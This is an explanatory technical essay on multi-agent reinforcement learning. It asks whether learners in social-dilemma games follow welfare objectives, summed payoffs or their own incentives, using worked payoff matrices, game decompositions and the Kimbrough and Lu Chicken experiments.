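# Do multi-agent learners follow social welfare or the payoff structure when welfare is not the sum of payoffs?

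## What are welfare, summed payoffs and payoff structure, and how can they come apart?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. Much of the research concerns social dilemmas, which are games where individual incentives lead players away from an outcome they all prefer. A standard example is fishing fleets that exhaust a shared stock. Researchers study when agents learn to cooperate despite these incentives, and they usually measure success by adding up the players' rewards.

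That total is only one way to judge how well a group has done. An evaluator might also care how evenly payoffs are distributed, how the game affects people who do not play it, or what resources it took to get the players to cooperate. Here, "welfare objective" means any measure an evaluator uses to judge outcomes. "Summed payoffs" means the unweighted total of the players' payoffs. "Payoff structure" means how each player's payoff depends on its own and the others' actions, and so what each has an incentive to do. In the most familiar games, the outcome with the highest total also ranks first under most welfare objectives, so reaching it gives little evidence of what an agent responds to.

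### Four two-player games

In the simplest games of this kind, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both players face the same payoffs, four numbers describe the game. Each player gets R (reward) when both cooperate and P (punishment) when both defect. When only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S (sucker) and the defector gets T (temptation). In the matrices below, the row player's payoff comes first.

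The Prisoner's Dilemma has the ordering T > R > P > S. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give it these payoffs:

| Prisoner's Dilemma | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| D | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does: 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 each would get if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

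In Chicken, which biologists often call Snowdrift, mutual defection is the worst result for everyone: T > R > S > P.

| Chicken | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| D | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player does best by defecting if the other cooperates and by cooperating if the other defects. If neither player randomises, the equilibria are the two unequal outcomes, in which one player defects and the other cooperates.

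The Stag Hunt has R > T > P > S. Nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, but cooperating alone is costly.

| Stag Hunt | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria here, and the difficulty is one of trust. The harmony game, finally, has R > T and S > P, so cooperating is always the better choice for the player who does it:

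| Harmony game | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| D | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

It is no dilemma at all, which makes it a useful control.

*Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* sorts these games by whether T exceeds R and whether P exceeds S. Leibo and colleagues call the motive to defect greed when T exceeds R and fear when P exceeds S. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, Chicken has only greed, the Stag Hunt has only fear, and the harmony game has neither. In all four matrices, though, the total payoff is highest when both players cooperate.

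### How a selfish learner learns

A reinforcement learner need not know any of these numbers in advance. It tries an action, receives a reward and revises its estimate of how good that action is. Q-learning, the method behind many of the experiments, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step it makes this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

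Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the max term is the highest estimate for any action in s′. The step size α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. The learner mostly picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one. In a repeated matrix game, the situation can be what both players did in the last round.

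A selfish learner trains only on its own payoff. Suppose one with a step size of 0.1 and no weight on the future currently values defection at 2. It defects against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma above and gets 4, so its estimate rises to 2.2. The other player got 0 instead of the 3 it could have had, but that loss does not affect the update. Whether welfare can influence such a learner indirectly is a separate question. To the learner, the other player is only part of a changing environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that an independent learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem only while the other agents' behavior stays fixed, which is no longer the case once they are all learning.

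Selfish learners can still cooperate when the game repeats, because a partner can respond to defection today by defecting in later rounds. Suppose the partner in the same Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting now is worth 4 at once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is therefore worth more whenever γ is above one third. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved that, under broad conditions, two Q-learners learn to cooperate without either one valuing the total payoff. The strategy they learn, called Pavlov or win-stay, lose-shift, repeats a move that gave a high payoff and changes one that did not.

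### The sum as a measure of welfare

Papers in the field commonly call the sum "utilitarian welfare", after the ethical view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses the unweighted sum of rewards and notes that this is common in the literature. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) uses "social welfare" and "utilitarian metric" interchangeably for the same sum. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also uses the sum, but adds a separate equality score based on the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, because the sum does not show how unequally rewards are distributed.

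Some definitions of a social dilemma already depend on the sum of payoffs. Willis and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma only if the total rises whenever an agent switches from defecting to cooperating. With two players and two actions, that requires 2R > T + S and T + S > 2P. Any game that meets these conditions has its highest total at mutual cooperation, so a high rate of cooperation always comes with a high total. The definition is reasonable, but it excludes in advance the games that could be used to tell which of the two the agents were responding to.

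For the sum to measure welfare, the payoffs have to be on a common scale, count equally, and cover everyone whom the outcome affects. Scale is easy to overlook because rewards in a simulation are just numbers. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study a game in which two players must agree on one of two options. One option pays (4, 1), the other pays (2, 2), and failing to agree pays nothing. By the sum, the first option is better, 5 to 4. If the second player's payoffs are recorded in units a third the size, the options become (4, 3) and (2, 6), and the second is better, 8 to 7, although neither player's incentives have changed. Judging by the worse-off player's payoff has the same problem, since the change of units makes the first option better instead of the second. The product of the two payoffs ties the options under both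 scales, at 4 each before the change and 12 each after it. As Stastny and colleagues note, those who doubt that one person's utility can be compared with another's tend to want a measure that ranks the options the same way whatever units are used.

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026), which concerns an AI agent acting for several people at once, notes that welfare with unequal weights can still be written as a sum if each person's rewards are multiplied by the right factor. This rescaling does not work when welfare is the product or the minimum of people's payoffs.

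### When mutual cooperation stops giving the highest sum

The condition 2R > T + S has a long history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives a slightly weaker form, R ≥ ½(T + S), names it after Rapoport, Chammah and Axelrod, who used it, and notes that some authors include it in the definition of the game. Leibo and colleagues list the strict version among their inequalities for a social dilemma, and the more recent *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* also includes it in the definition of the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the ordering T > R > P > S does not imply this condition. A game can keep every incentive to defect, and make mutual cooperation better for both players than mutual defection, while another pattern of play gives both players more than mutual cooperation does.

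McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, use such a case, with R = 3, S = −1, T = 9 and P = 0. Mutual cooperation yields a total of 6, and either unequal outcome yields 8. If the players alternate between the two unequal outcomes, each averages 4 a round.

The players can earn more than they would from mutual cooperation even without coordinating. If each cooperates independently with probability p, the expected payoff per player is p²R + p(1 − p)(T + S) + (1 − p)²P. The slope of this expression at p = 1 is 2R − (T + S), so when the condition fails, both players gain if each cooperates slightly less than always. With these payoffs, the best p is 0.8, which gives each player 3.2. Turn-taking gives a higher payoff still because it avoids both mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

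Taking turns can also give players more than mutual cooperation where there is no dilemma. McAvoy and colleagues describe a harmony game with R = 1, S = 2, T = 0.5 and P = 0. Each player does best to cooperate whatever the other does, and two cooperators get 1 each, but taking turns would give them an average of 1.25 each. Experiments on whether selfish learners find such patterns therefore provide information that experiments on the standard matrices do not.

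### Inequality, outsiders and hidden costs

Turn-taking separates mutual cooperation from the highest sum. The remaining separations set the sum itself against welfare.

An evaluator may give some players more weight than others, or count inequality as a loss. Suppose a game can end with payoffs of (10, 1) or (5, 5):

| Measure | (10, 1) | (5, 5) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 10 | (10, 1) |
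| Product | 10 | 25 | (5, 5) |
| Minimum | 1 | 5 | (5, 5) |

The minimum is often called Rawlsian or egalitarian welfare, and the product is called Nash welfare, after John Nash's work on bargaining. A weighted sum also reverses the unweighted sum's ranking if the second player's weight is more than 1.25 times the first's. Nash welfare is usually defined as the product of the players' gains over a baseline, such as what each gets if they fail to agree, so the ranking can depend on the baseline chosen. The table uses a baseline of zero. With a baseline of −20, (10, 1) has the higher product, 630 compared with 625.

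*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports all three kinds of measure: the total return, the return of the worst-off agent, and a form of Nash welfare whose baseline differs between games. It averages each agent's return over many episodes before computing these measures. The averaging greatly affects how turn-taking is scored, because turn-taking looks very unequal in any one round but perfectly equal over a long run.

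In the standard games these measures seldom conflict. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 scenarios for testing language models on six classic two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. The sum, the minimum and the product of the payoffs picked out the same best outcomes in 90% of the scenarios. The exceptions were all Chicken scenarios, roughly two in five of the 379 in the set. In Chicken, mutual cooperation often has the same sum as an outcome in which only one player gives way. Because the measures mostly agreed, Cobben and colleagues report only the sum in their main results. That is sensible for a benchmark, but we can't tell from a good score on most of these scenarios which measure, if any, a model was tracking.

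Welfare can also differ from summed payoffs when the game affects people who are not playing it. The "cooperation" that Bertrand and colleagues set out to explain includes pricing algorithms that keep prices high together. This is mutual cooperation for the sellers and maximises their combined earnings, but their customers pay higher prices. If the sellers are playing the Prisoner's Dilemma above, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises their total from 2 to 6. If the higher prices cost customers 5, the move leaves sellers and customers together worse off by 1, although the payoff matrix is unchanged.

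Getting players to cooperate can also reduce welfare in ways the payoff matrix omits. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, modelled a population playing a Prisoner's Dilemma in which some members give up payoff to punish defectors or, in another version, to reward cooperators. Punishment usually produced more cooperation, but reward usually produced a higher total payoff once the effects of the incentives themselves were included. They also modelled an outside institution that provided the incentives, and subtracted its spending from welfare. For a reward scheme that delivered only 0.7 units of benefit per unit spent, welfare peaked when about half the population cooperated, even though stronger rewards would have raised cooperation further. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*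 (2026) derives a similar divergence analytically, and finds cases where minimising the institution's spending also leads away from the best policy. The 2024 model is good evidence that raising cooperation does not always raise welfare, but it is no evidence about what reinforcement learners do in such cases, because its players copy more successful members of the population and do not learn from their own rewards.

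### Three hypotheses

If learners follow the welfare objective, changing how the evaluator measures welfare, without changing any payoffs, should change how they play. If they follow summed payoffs, they should move to the outcome with the highest total, even if it is unequal. If they follow their own incentives, their play should depend on how each player's actions affect that player's own payoff, and the total should matter only where it coincides with those incentives.

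In the game with R = 3, S = −1, T = 9 and P = 0, welfare, summed payoffs and individual incentives favor different outcomes if the evaluator judges each round by its worse-off player. Mutual cooperation then scores 3, mutual defection 0 and the unequal outcomes −1, so learners that follow the welfare objective should cooperate. Learners that follow the sum should settle on one cooperating and the other defecting. In a single round, learners that follow their own incentives should both defect.

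Repetition makes the last prediction much less sharp. Turn-taking gives each player an average of 4 a round, so two patient selfish learners could arrive at it for their own gain, and finding them there would not show that they care about the total. A fixed division of roles, in which one player always cooperates and the other always defects, would be better evidence. The total is still 8 in every round, but the cooperating player gets −1 and could get 0 by defecting. A selfish learner would therefore have a reason to defect, while a learner that followed the sum would have a reason to keep cooperating.

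## Can a learner that sees only its own reward respond to welfare at all?

In a game played once, a selfish learner compares only the payoffs it gets from its own actions. Any part of its payoff that depends only on what the other players do doesn't affect that comparison. This part can be large enough to determine which outcome has the highest total payoff, so a designer can change which outcome that is without changing anyone's incentives. The argument fails once players remember what the others did, and it doesn't apply to a few learning rules even without memory.

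### The invariance argument

Write a player's payoff as u(a, o), where a is the player's own action and o stands for the actions of all the others. Now add a bonus or penalty g(o) that depends only on what the others do. For any two of the player's own actions, a and a′, the difference in payoff is

[u(a, o) + g(o)] − [u(a′, o) + g(o)] = u(a, o) − u(a′, o)

The bonus cancels, so changing only its own action changes a player's payoff by the same amount as before. The player's best action against any given o is therefore unchanged, and so are the Nash equilibria. This also holds when players randomise, because the bonus still cancels when payoffs are averaged.

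Learning by small steps leads to the same result. Suppose that a player cooperates with probability x and its partner with probability y, and that the player adjusts x in whichever direction raises its expected payoff. That payoff changes with x at the rate

y(R − T) + (1 − y)(S − P)

Each learning step depends on the payoffs only through the differences R − T and S − P, where R and T are the payoffs against a cooperator and S and P are the payoffs against a defector. Adding the same amount to both payoffs in either pair therefore doesn't change any learning step.

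In a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, subtracting 4 from a player's payoff whenever the other player cooperates changes R to −1 and T to 1 but leaves S and P the same.

| Original game | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

| 4 subtracted | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |
| D | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting still gains a player 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. The learning rate of change is −(1 + y) in both games, so two gradient learners that start from the same point follow the same path in both, and end up defecting. But the totals have turned over. Subtracting 2 instead of 4 gives a third case, in which the unequal outcomes have the highest total:

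| Total payoff | Original | 2 subtracted | 4 subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | **6** | 2 | −2 |
| One cooperates | 5 | **3** | 1 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | **2** |

This holds in any finite game, not just the Prisoner's Dilemma. A designer can pick any outcome and add a large bonus to each player's payoff exactly when all the other players play their parts in that outcome. A large enough bonus gives the outcome the highest total payoff without changing any player's incentives.

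Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, call two games strategically equivalent if they differ only by a bonus to each player that depends only on the other players' actions. They also consider games whose payoffs consist entirely of such bonuses. For example, if each of two players gets 4 when the other cooperates and 0 when the other defects, they get 8 in total if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Neither player's action affects its own payoff, so every outcome is an equilibrium. A learner that maximized the sum of payoffs would cooperate, while a selfish learner would have no reason to prefer either action.

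### The potential, harmonic and nonstrategic components

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, turned this observation into a general method for decomposing games. They represent a game as a network in which each outcome is a point and a link joins any two outcomes that differ only in one player's action. The number on the link is what that player gains by switching. Two games with the same numbers on their links are strategically equivalent, even if their payoffs differ.

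The nonstrategic component is the part of each player's payoff that depends only on the others' actions. For each combination of the others' actions, it equals the player's average payoff across its own actions. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma above, it is (3 + 5)/2 = 4 when the partner cooperates and (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 when the partner defects. Subtracting it leaves the part that contains all the game's incentives, which is −1 for cooperating and 1 for defecting when the partner cooperates, and −0.5 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting when the partner defects.

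The potential component is the part of the remainder in which a single function of the outcome, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. Each player that improves its own payoff therefore also raises the potential, and the players must eventually reach an outcome where none of them can gain by changing only its own action.

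In the harmonic component, the amounts that players would gain or lose by changing their own actions add up to zero at every outcome. The standard example is Matching Pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins 1 from the other if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. At every outcome, the loser would gain 2 by switching and the winner would lose 2. When the loser switches, the other player becomes the loser, so someone always has a reason to switch and the incentives form a cycle.

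Candogan and colleagues prove that every finite game can be split in exactly one way into a sum of one component of each kind. Games with no harmonic component always have an equilibrium in which no player randomises, while games with no potential component almost never do. In games with no potential component, it is always an equilibrium for every player to choose among its actions with equal probability.

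Any two-player game described by R, S, T and P alone has no harmonic component, because in a cycle through its four outcomes each player's gain from switching to defection cancels the other player's loss from switching back. For the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the potential is 0 if both cooperate, 2 if one does and 3 if neither does, and it is the same in all three versions. It ranks the outcomes in the opposite order from the sum of payoffs in the original game, but in the same order in the version with 4 subtracted. Hwang and Rey-Bellet describe games of this type as equivalent to games in which all players receive the same payoff. Selfish players in a Prisoner's Dilemma thus behave as if their common goal were to raise the potential rather than the sum.

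The nonstrategic component does not affect where the equilibria are, but it largely determines how good they are. Candogan and colleagues judge this by Pareto optimality, which means that no other outcome makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. They show that in any game with at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises, changing only the nonstrategic component can make those equilibria exactly the Pareto optimal outcomes. Their construction first shifts payoffs so that every player gets zero at every such equilibrium. It then subtracts a large amount from a player's payoff wherever the others' actions are not part of any of these equilibria. At every other outcome, nobody gets more than zero and someone gets less, so the equilibria also have the highest sum. The Prisoner's Dilemma with 4 subtracted shows the same effect, since mutual defection gives each player 1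 and no outcome gives anyone more.

So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, study learners who gradually improve their own payoffs without knowing what the others want. They prove that if an equilibrium in which players randomise is stable in a suitably strong sense, then no nearby joint change of strategy would make every player better off, as measured by payoffs with the nonstrategic part removed. They remove that part because the learning processes they study ignore it. This does not contradict the earlier findings, because mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is also collectively rational by this standard. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 or 2 compared with defecting, and the benefit to the other player no longer counts. The theorem helps show which equilibria learners can reach, but it guarantees nothing about the payoffs they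 will actually receive there.

### Predicting whether learners settle

If only the potential and harmonic components matter to such learners, their relative sizes should help to predict how learning goes. Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, tested this. Their measure, potentialness, is

size of potential part / (size of potential part + size of harmonic part)

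where size refers to the gains on the links of the network. It runs from 0 for a game with no potential component to 1 for a game with no harmonic component. Matching Pennies scores 0.00 and the Prisoner's Dilemma 1.00.

The experiment used a million games with random payoffs for each combination of number of players and number of actions, grouped by potentialness. It ran online mirror descent, an algorithm that repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions that give a player higher payoffs, on games from each group. A run counted as converged if, within 2,000 steps, no player could improve its payoff by more than a tiny fraction. Games with potentialness below 0.4 rarely converged, and games above 0.6 mostly did. The comparison covered only games with at least one strict equilibrium, where any player who alone changed its action would get a lower payoff, so the difference is not simply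 due to some games lacking such an equilibrium.

Bichler and colleagues also split several auctions and contests into their potential and harmonic components and recombined them in different proportions. Each game had a threshold of potentialness above which the algorithm converged. In these games, the threshold coincided with the appearance of a strict equilibrium, which is a simpler explanation for these results than potentialness.

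The measure excludes the nonstrategic component, so all three versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma above score 1.00, even though the outcome with the highest total is not the same in all three. A high score is a reason to expect that learners will settle on some outcome, but in the original game they settle on the one with the lowest total.

### Changing the scale of one player's payoffs

A second way to change which outcome has the highest total is to multiply one player's payoffs by a positive number. Like the change of units in the game studied by Stastny and colleagues, this doesn't change any player's preferences. If the row player's payoffs in the original Prisoner's Dilemma are doubled, mutual cooperation totals 9, but the outcome where the row player defects and the column player cooperates totals 10. Any factor above 1.5 has this effect, and the equilibrium is still mutual defection.

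Unlike a nonstrategic bonus, rescaling changes the payoff gap between a player's actions. The equilibria stay the same, but learning can become faster, slower, or more or less random.

Even the decomposition depends on the scale of the payoffs. In *Decomposition of Games*, Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues (2020) double one player's payoffs in Matching Pennies. The game keeps its single equilibrium, in which both players choose each side half the time, but it is no longer purely harmonic. Its harmonic component has payoffs of 3/2 and −3/2, and the remainder is a potential component. By the formula of Bichler and colleagues, potentialness rises from 0 to 0.25, although the players' preferences have not changed. Potentialness scores should therefore be interpreted with caution when the players' payoffs have no natural common scale.

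How much scale matters to a learner depends on the algorithm:

- **Gradient methods.** Doubling a player's payoffs doubles its gradient, which has the same effect as doubling its step size. The mirror descent algorithm above is sensitive to scale in this way, because it multiplies payoffs by the step size before using them.
- **Softmax choice.** Some learners choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(payoff/β), where a larger β means more random choices. So and Ma analyse a process built on this rule. With β = 1, a player facing a cooperator in the original game gains 2 by defecting, so the rule gives defection a probability of 88%. With doubled payoffs the gain is 4 and the probability is 98%. A bonus that depends only on the partner's action cancels out of the rule altogether.
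- **Q-learning with occasional random actions.** If all rewards double and the initial estimates are zero, every later estimate doubles as well. Their order does not change, so the learner makes the same choices. This no longer holds if the initial estimates are fixed at some other value, since an estimate of 10 is optimistic when rewards go up to 5 but not when they go up to 20.

Algorithms that divide rewards by their typical size before learning from them remove most of the effect of rescaling. With other algorithms, a change in play after rescaling may be due to step size or exploration, so it is not by itself evidence that the learners respond to the sum of payoffs.

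### Learning rules that react to the level of payoffs

The invariance argument assumes that a learner compares its actions against the same behaviour by the others. Q-learning does this only approximately, because it updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken. Suppose a learner without memory last cooperated when its partner was also cooperating, and both have since drifted into defection. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, its estimates might be about 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it will try cooperating again. If 4 is subtracted from its payoff whenever its partner cooperates, the estimates would be about −1 and 1, and it will keep defecting. The incentives in a single round are identical in the two games, but the out-of-date estimate for cooperating still includes the nonstrategic part of the payoff from when the partner cooperated. Against a partner that keeps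 defecting, a few more trials of cooperating correct the estimate. If both players are learning, the outcome depends on the algorithm's settings.

Other learning rules are designed to use the level of payoffs. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) examines an existing algorithm in which each agent sees only its own actions and payoffs. In the long run, if every agent follows it, the group still spends nearly all of its time at an outcome with the highest sum of payoffs.

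The algorithm uses payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each player keeps a baseline action and a baseline payoff, and is in one of two states, called content and discontent. A content player repeats its baseline action, apart from very rare experiments. If its payoff changes, whether through its own experiment or someone else's action, it will probably become discontent. A discontent player chooses actions at random. After each round it becomes content with probability ε^(1 − u), where u is its payoff from that round and ε is a small positive number. When it becomes content, the action and payoff from that round become its new baseline.

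The sum of payoffs affects which outcome the group settles on because all the players have to become content there together. Their separate probabilities of becoming content multiply, so the exponents add up, and the combined probability is ε^(N − W) for N players with a total payoff of W. Shah and Marden use a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 0.5, S = 0, T = 0.8 and P = 0.2. With ε = 0.01, discontent players who happen to cooperate together both become content with a probability of 1 in 100, compared with about 1 in 250 for an unequal outcome and about 1 in 1,600 for mutual defection. Leaving any settled outcome requires a rare experiment, so all of them are about equally hard to leave. As ε gets smaller, the group therefore comes to spend nearly all its time in the outcome that is easiest to enter.

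The guarantee holds for interdependent games, in which any group of players can always affect the payoff of someone outside the group. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition with 2 or 5 subtracted, but not with 4, because a defector then gets 1 whatever the other player does. With 5 subtracted, the algorithm would settle on mutual defection. With 2 subtracted, it would settle on one player cooperating and the other defecting, even though the cooperator gets 0 and could get 1. A stable division into cooperator and defector is therefore good evidence against ordinary selfish learning, but it does not prove that the learners receive any information about each other's payoffs. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) extends the guarantee to payoffs with random disturbances, as long as the disturbances are independent from round to round and take finitely many values.

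The high total does not show that each of these learners values it. When its partner always cooperates, the learner in Shah and Marden's Prisoner's Dilemma learns to defect, because defecting gives it a payoff of 0.8 instead of 0.5 and the partner keeps cooperating whatever it does. The high total appears only when every player reacts to its own payoff in the same way.

The total that the group maximises also depends on how each player's payoff is weighted. One parameter of the algorithm controls how strongly a player's payoff affects its chance of becoming content. If one player doubles its parameter, the group maximises a sum in which that player's payoff counts twice. In the same game, this moves the group from mutual cooperation, worth 1.5 under this weighting, to the outcome where that player exploits the other, worth 1.6.

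Shah and Marden prove that if players see only their own actions and payoffs, and an algorithm reaches the highest sum of payoffs in every interdependent game, then in some game a player can gain by switching to another algorithm. The proof uses the fact that rescaling a player's payoffs doesn't change its preferences, and extends this idea to uneven stretching. One player runs the same algorithm but feeds it distorted payoffs, entering 0.8 as 0.9 and 0.5 as 0.02, which the others can't detect. The distorted total is 0.9 when this player exploits its partner and 0.52 when both cooperate, so the group moves to exploitation. The player's actual payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

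This exception is important because it shows that players who see only their own rewards can still reach the highest total. But the result depends on all players following a special rule, which a player trying to maximise its own payoff would have reason to abandon. It gives little reason to expect the same of standard reinforcement learners, which shift towards whatever behaviour has earned them the most reward.

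### Where memory breaks the argument

For standard learners, the more important exception is repeated play. The invariance argument holds the others' actions fixed while a player compares its own. This assumption is explicit in So and Ma, where players are myopic, meaning that they do not try to influence how the others will behave later. That is reasonable for one driver among thousands at a junction, but not for two players who meet again and remember what happened.

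In a repeated game with memory, a player's action in this round can change its partner's action in the next. The bonus g(o) still adds the same amount to this round's payoff whichever action the player chooses. But the next round's bonus depends on the partner's next action, and therefore partly on what the player does now. This effect enters the Q-learning update through the value of the next situation, because that situation includes the actions both players have just taken.

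The three versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma show how much difference this makes. Take again the partner that defects forever after the first defection. In terms of T, R and P, a selfish player does better by cooperating throughout if

γ > (T − R)/(T − P)

Subtracting an amount k whenever the other player cooperates lowers T and R equally but leaves P unchanged, so the numerator stays at 2 while the denominator falls from 4 to 4 − k. In the original game, cooperation is worthwhile for any γ above 0.5. If k is 1, γ has to be above two thirds. If k is 2 or more, no γ below 1 is high enough, because two cooperators no longer get more than two defectors. The same selfish learner can therefore cooperate in one game and defect in another, even when both games offer identical incentives in a single round.

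The learner is sensitive to its own future payoffs, which need not follow the total. With 1.5 subtracted, R = 1.5, S = 0, T = 3.5 and P = 1. The unequal outcomes now have the highest total, 3.5, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. Against the partner just described, a selfish player with γ above 0.8 still does better by always cooperating than by ever defecting.

A simpler game makes it possible to separate what a player gives from what comes back. Suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 and gives its partner 3. The 3 that each player receives is entirely nonstrategic in a single round, so neither has a reason to cooperate, although each act of cooperation raises the total by 2. Now suppose that the partner cooperates with probability p after the player has cooperated and with probability q after it has defected. Cooperating today raises the chance of receiving 3 tomorrow by p − q.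 It pays if

γ(p − q) × 3 > 1

With γ = 0.9, this requires p − q to be above about 0.37. A partner that copies the player's last move meets this condition, since p − q = 1. If the partner instead cooperates 60% of the time after cooperation and 40% after defection, p − q is only 0.2, and a selfish player does better by defecting.

This condition includes the 3 that the player receives when its partner cooperates, but not what the partner receives. If the player's cooperation gave the partner 30 instead of 3, each act would raise the total by 29, but the player's decision would be the same unless the larger benefit made the partner respond more strongly. A partner that is also learning from its payoffs may well do so, which gives the player a selfish reason to take the partner's payoff into account. The player's decision does not depend on effects on anyone who cannot respond, however large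 those effects are.

The two ways of moving the highest total therefore suit different experiments. In single-round games, or repeated games where players cannot condition on the past, changing the nonstrategic component moves the highest total without changing incentives. When players have memory, the same change also alters their incentives, so self-interest alone could explain a shift in play. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive constant avoids this problem. It scales every stream of future rewards equally, so the player ranks its strategies the same way however long the game lasts and whatever its partner remembers. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, doubling the row player's payoffs moves the highest total to the outcome where that player exploits its partner, but both players still need a γ above 0.5 to gain from cooperating with the unforgiving partner. If two patient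 learners moved from mutual cooperation to that exploitation, and the experimenter had ruled out effects of step size and exploration, their own incentives would not explain the change.

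## Does learned play move when the highest sum of payoffs moves?

Kimbrough and Lu (2005), in *Simple reinforcement learning agents*, ran an early and unusually direct test of this question. Two Q-learners repeatedly played eight games, each with payoffs that depended on a single number, d. In Chicken, changing d moves the highest total payoff from one outcome to another. In several other games, the highest total stays at the same outcome while the players' own incentives change, which makes these games useful checks on the Chicken result.

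Each learner saw only its own payoff and remembered only the previous round. The learning rate was 0.2 and the discount factor 0.95, so the next round's payoff counted for almost as much as the current one. For each value of d, Kimbrough and Lu ran 100 pairs for 200,000 rounds each and counted the outcomes in the last 100 rounds of every run, giving 10,000 plays for each value of d.

They also compared two ways of exploring. Under the ε-greedy rule, a learner takes the action with the lower estimate 1% of the time. Under the softmax rule, β starts at 5 and shrinks by 0.01% each round until it falls below 0.01, after about 62,000 rounds, when the learner switches to the ε-greedy rule. By the end, every learner was therefore still departing from its preferred action in 1% of rounds, so even a pair that had settled completely on mutual cooperation would produce each unequal outcome about 1%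 of the time. Counts of around 100 in 10,000 for those outcomes come from exploration alone.

### Chicken

Kimbrough and Lu's version of Chicken has these payoffs, with d between 0 and 2:

| Chicken | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 2 | d, 2 + d |
| D | 2 + d, d | 0, 0 |

Mutual cooperation always gives the two players a total of 4, while an unequal outcome gives 2 + 2d, so the highest total shifts from mutual cooperation to the unequal outcomes at d = 1. But a single round has the same three equilibria for every d above 0: the two unequal outcomes and one in which each player cooperates half the time.

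| d | Total if both cooperate | Total if one does | Both cooperate (softmax) | One cooperates (softmax) | Both cooperate (ε-greedy) | One cooperates (ε-greedy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 9,375 | 445 | 9,346 | 432 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3.5 | 8,759 | 1,056 | 6,485 | 3,349 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1,339 | 8,565 | 1,663 | 8,238 |
| 1.25 | 4 | 4.5 | 158 | 9,739 | 385 | 9,503 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 5 | 115 | 9,799 | 113 | 9,762 |

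With softmax exploration, mutual cooperation falls from 8,759 plays at d = 0.75 to 1,339 at d = 1 and 158 at d = 1.25. Learners that followed the sum would behave much like this. The equilibria of a single round do not predict any change, and below d = 1 the pairs mostly played an outcome that is not a single-round equilibrium.

But d also changes what each player can gain for itself. A player that defects against a cooperator, instead of cooperating, gains T − R = (2 + d) − 2 = d. A player that cooperates against a defector, instead of defecting, gains S − P = d − 0 = d. Both gains triple as d rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and both favour an outcome where one player defects and the other cooperates, so a learner with no information about the total would have the same incentives to move towards that outcome.

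The position of the change does not settle the matter either. In any symmetric game, T + S exceeds 2R exactly when the defector's gain from leaving mutual cooperation, T − R, exceeds the cooperator's loss, R − S. Under the same condition, a player that spent half its time as the defector and half as the cooperator would earn more than R. So the outcome with the highest total cannot change at d = 1 without these private comparisons changing there too.

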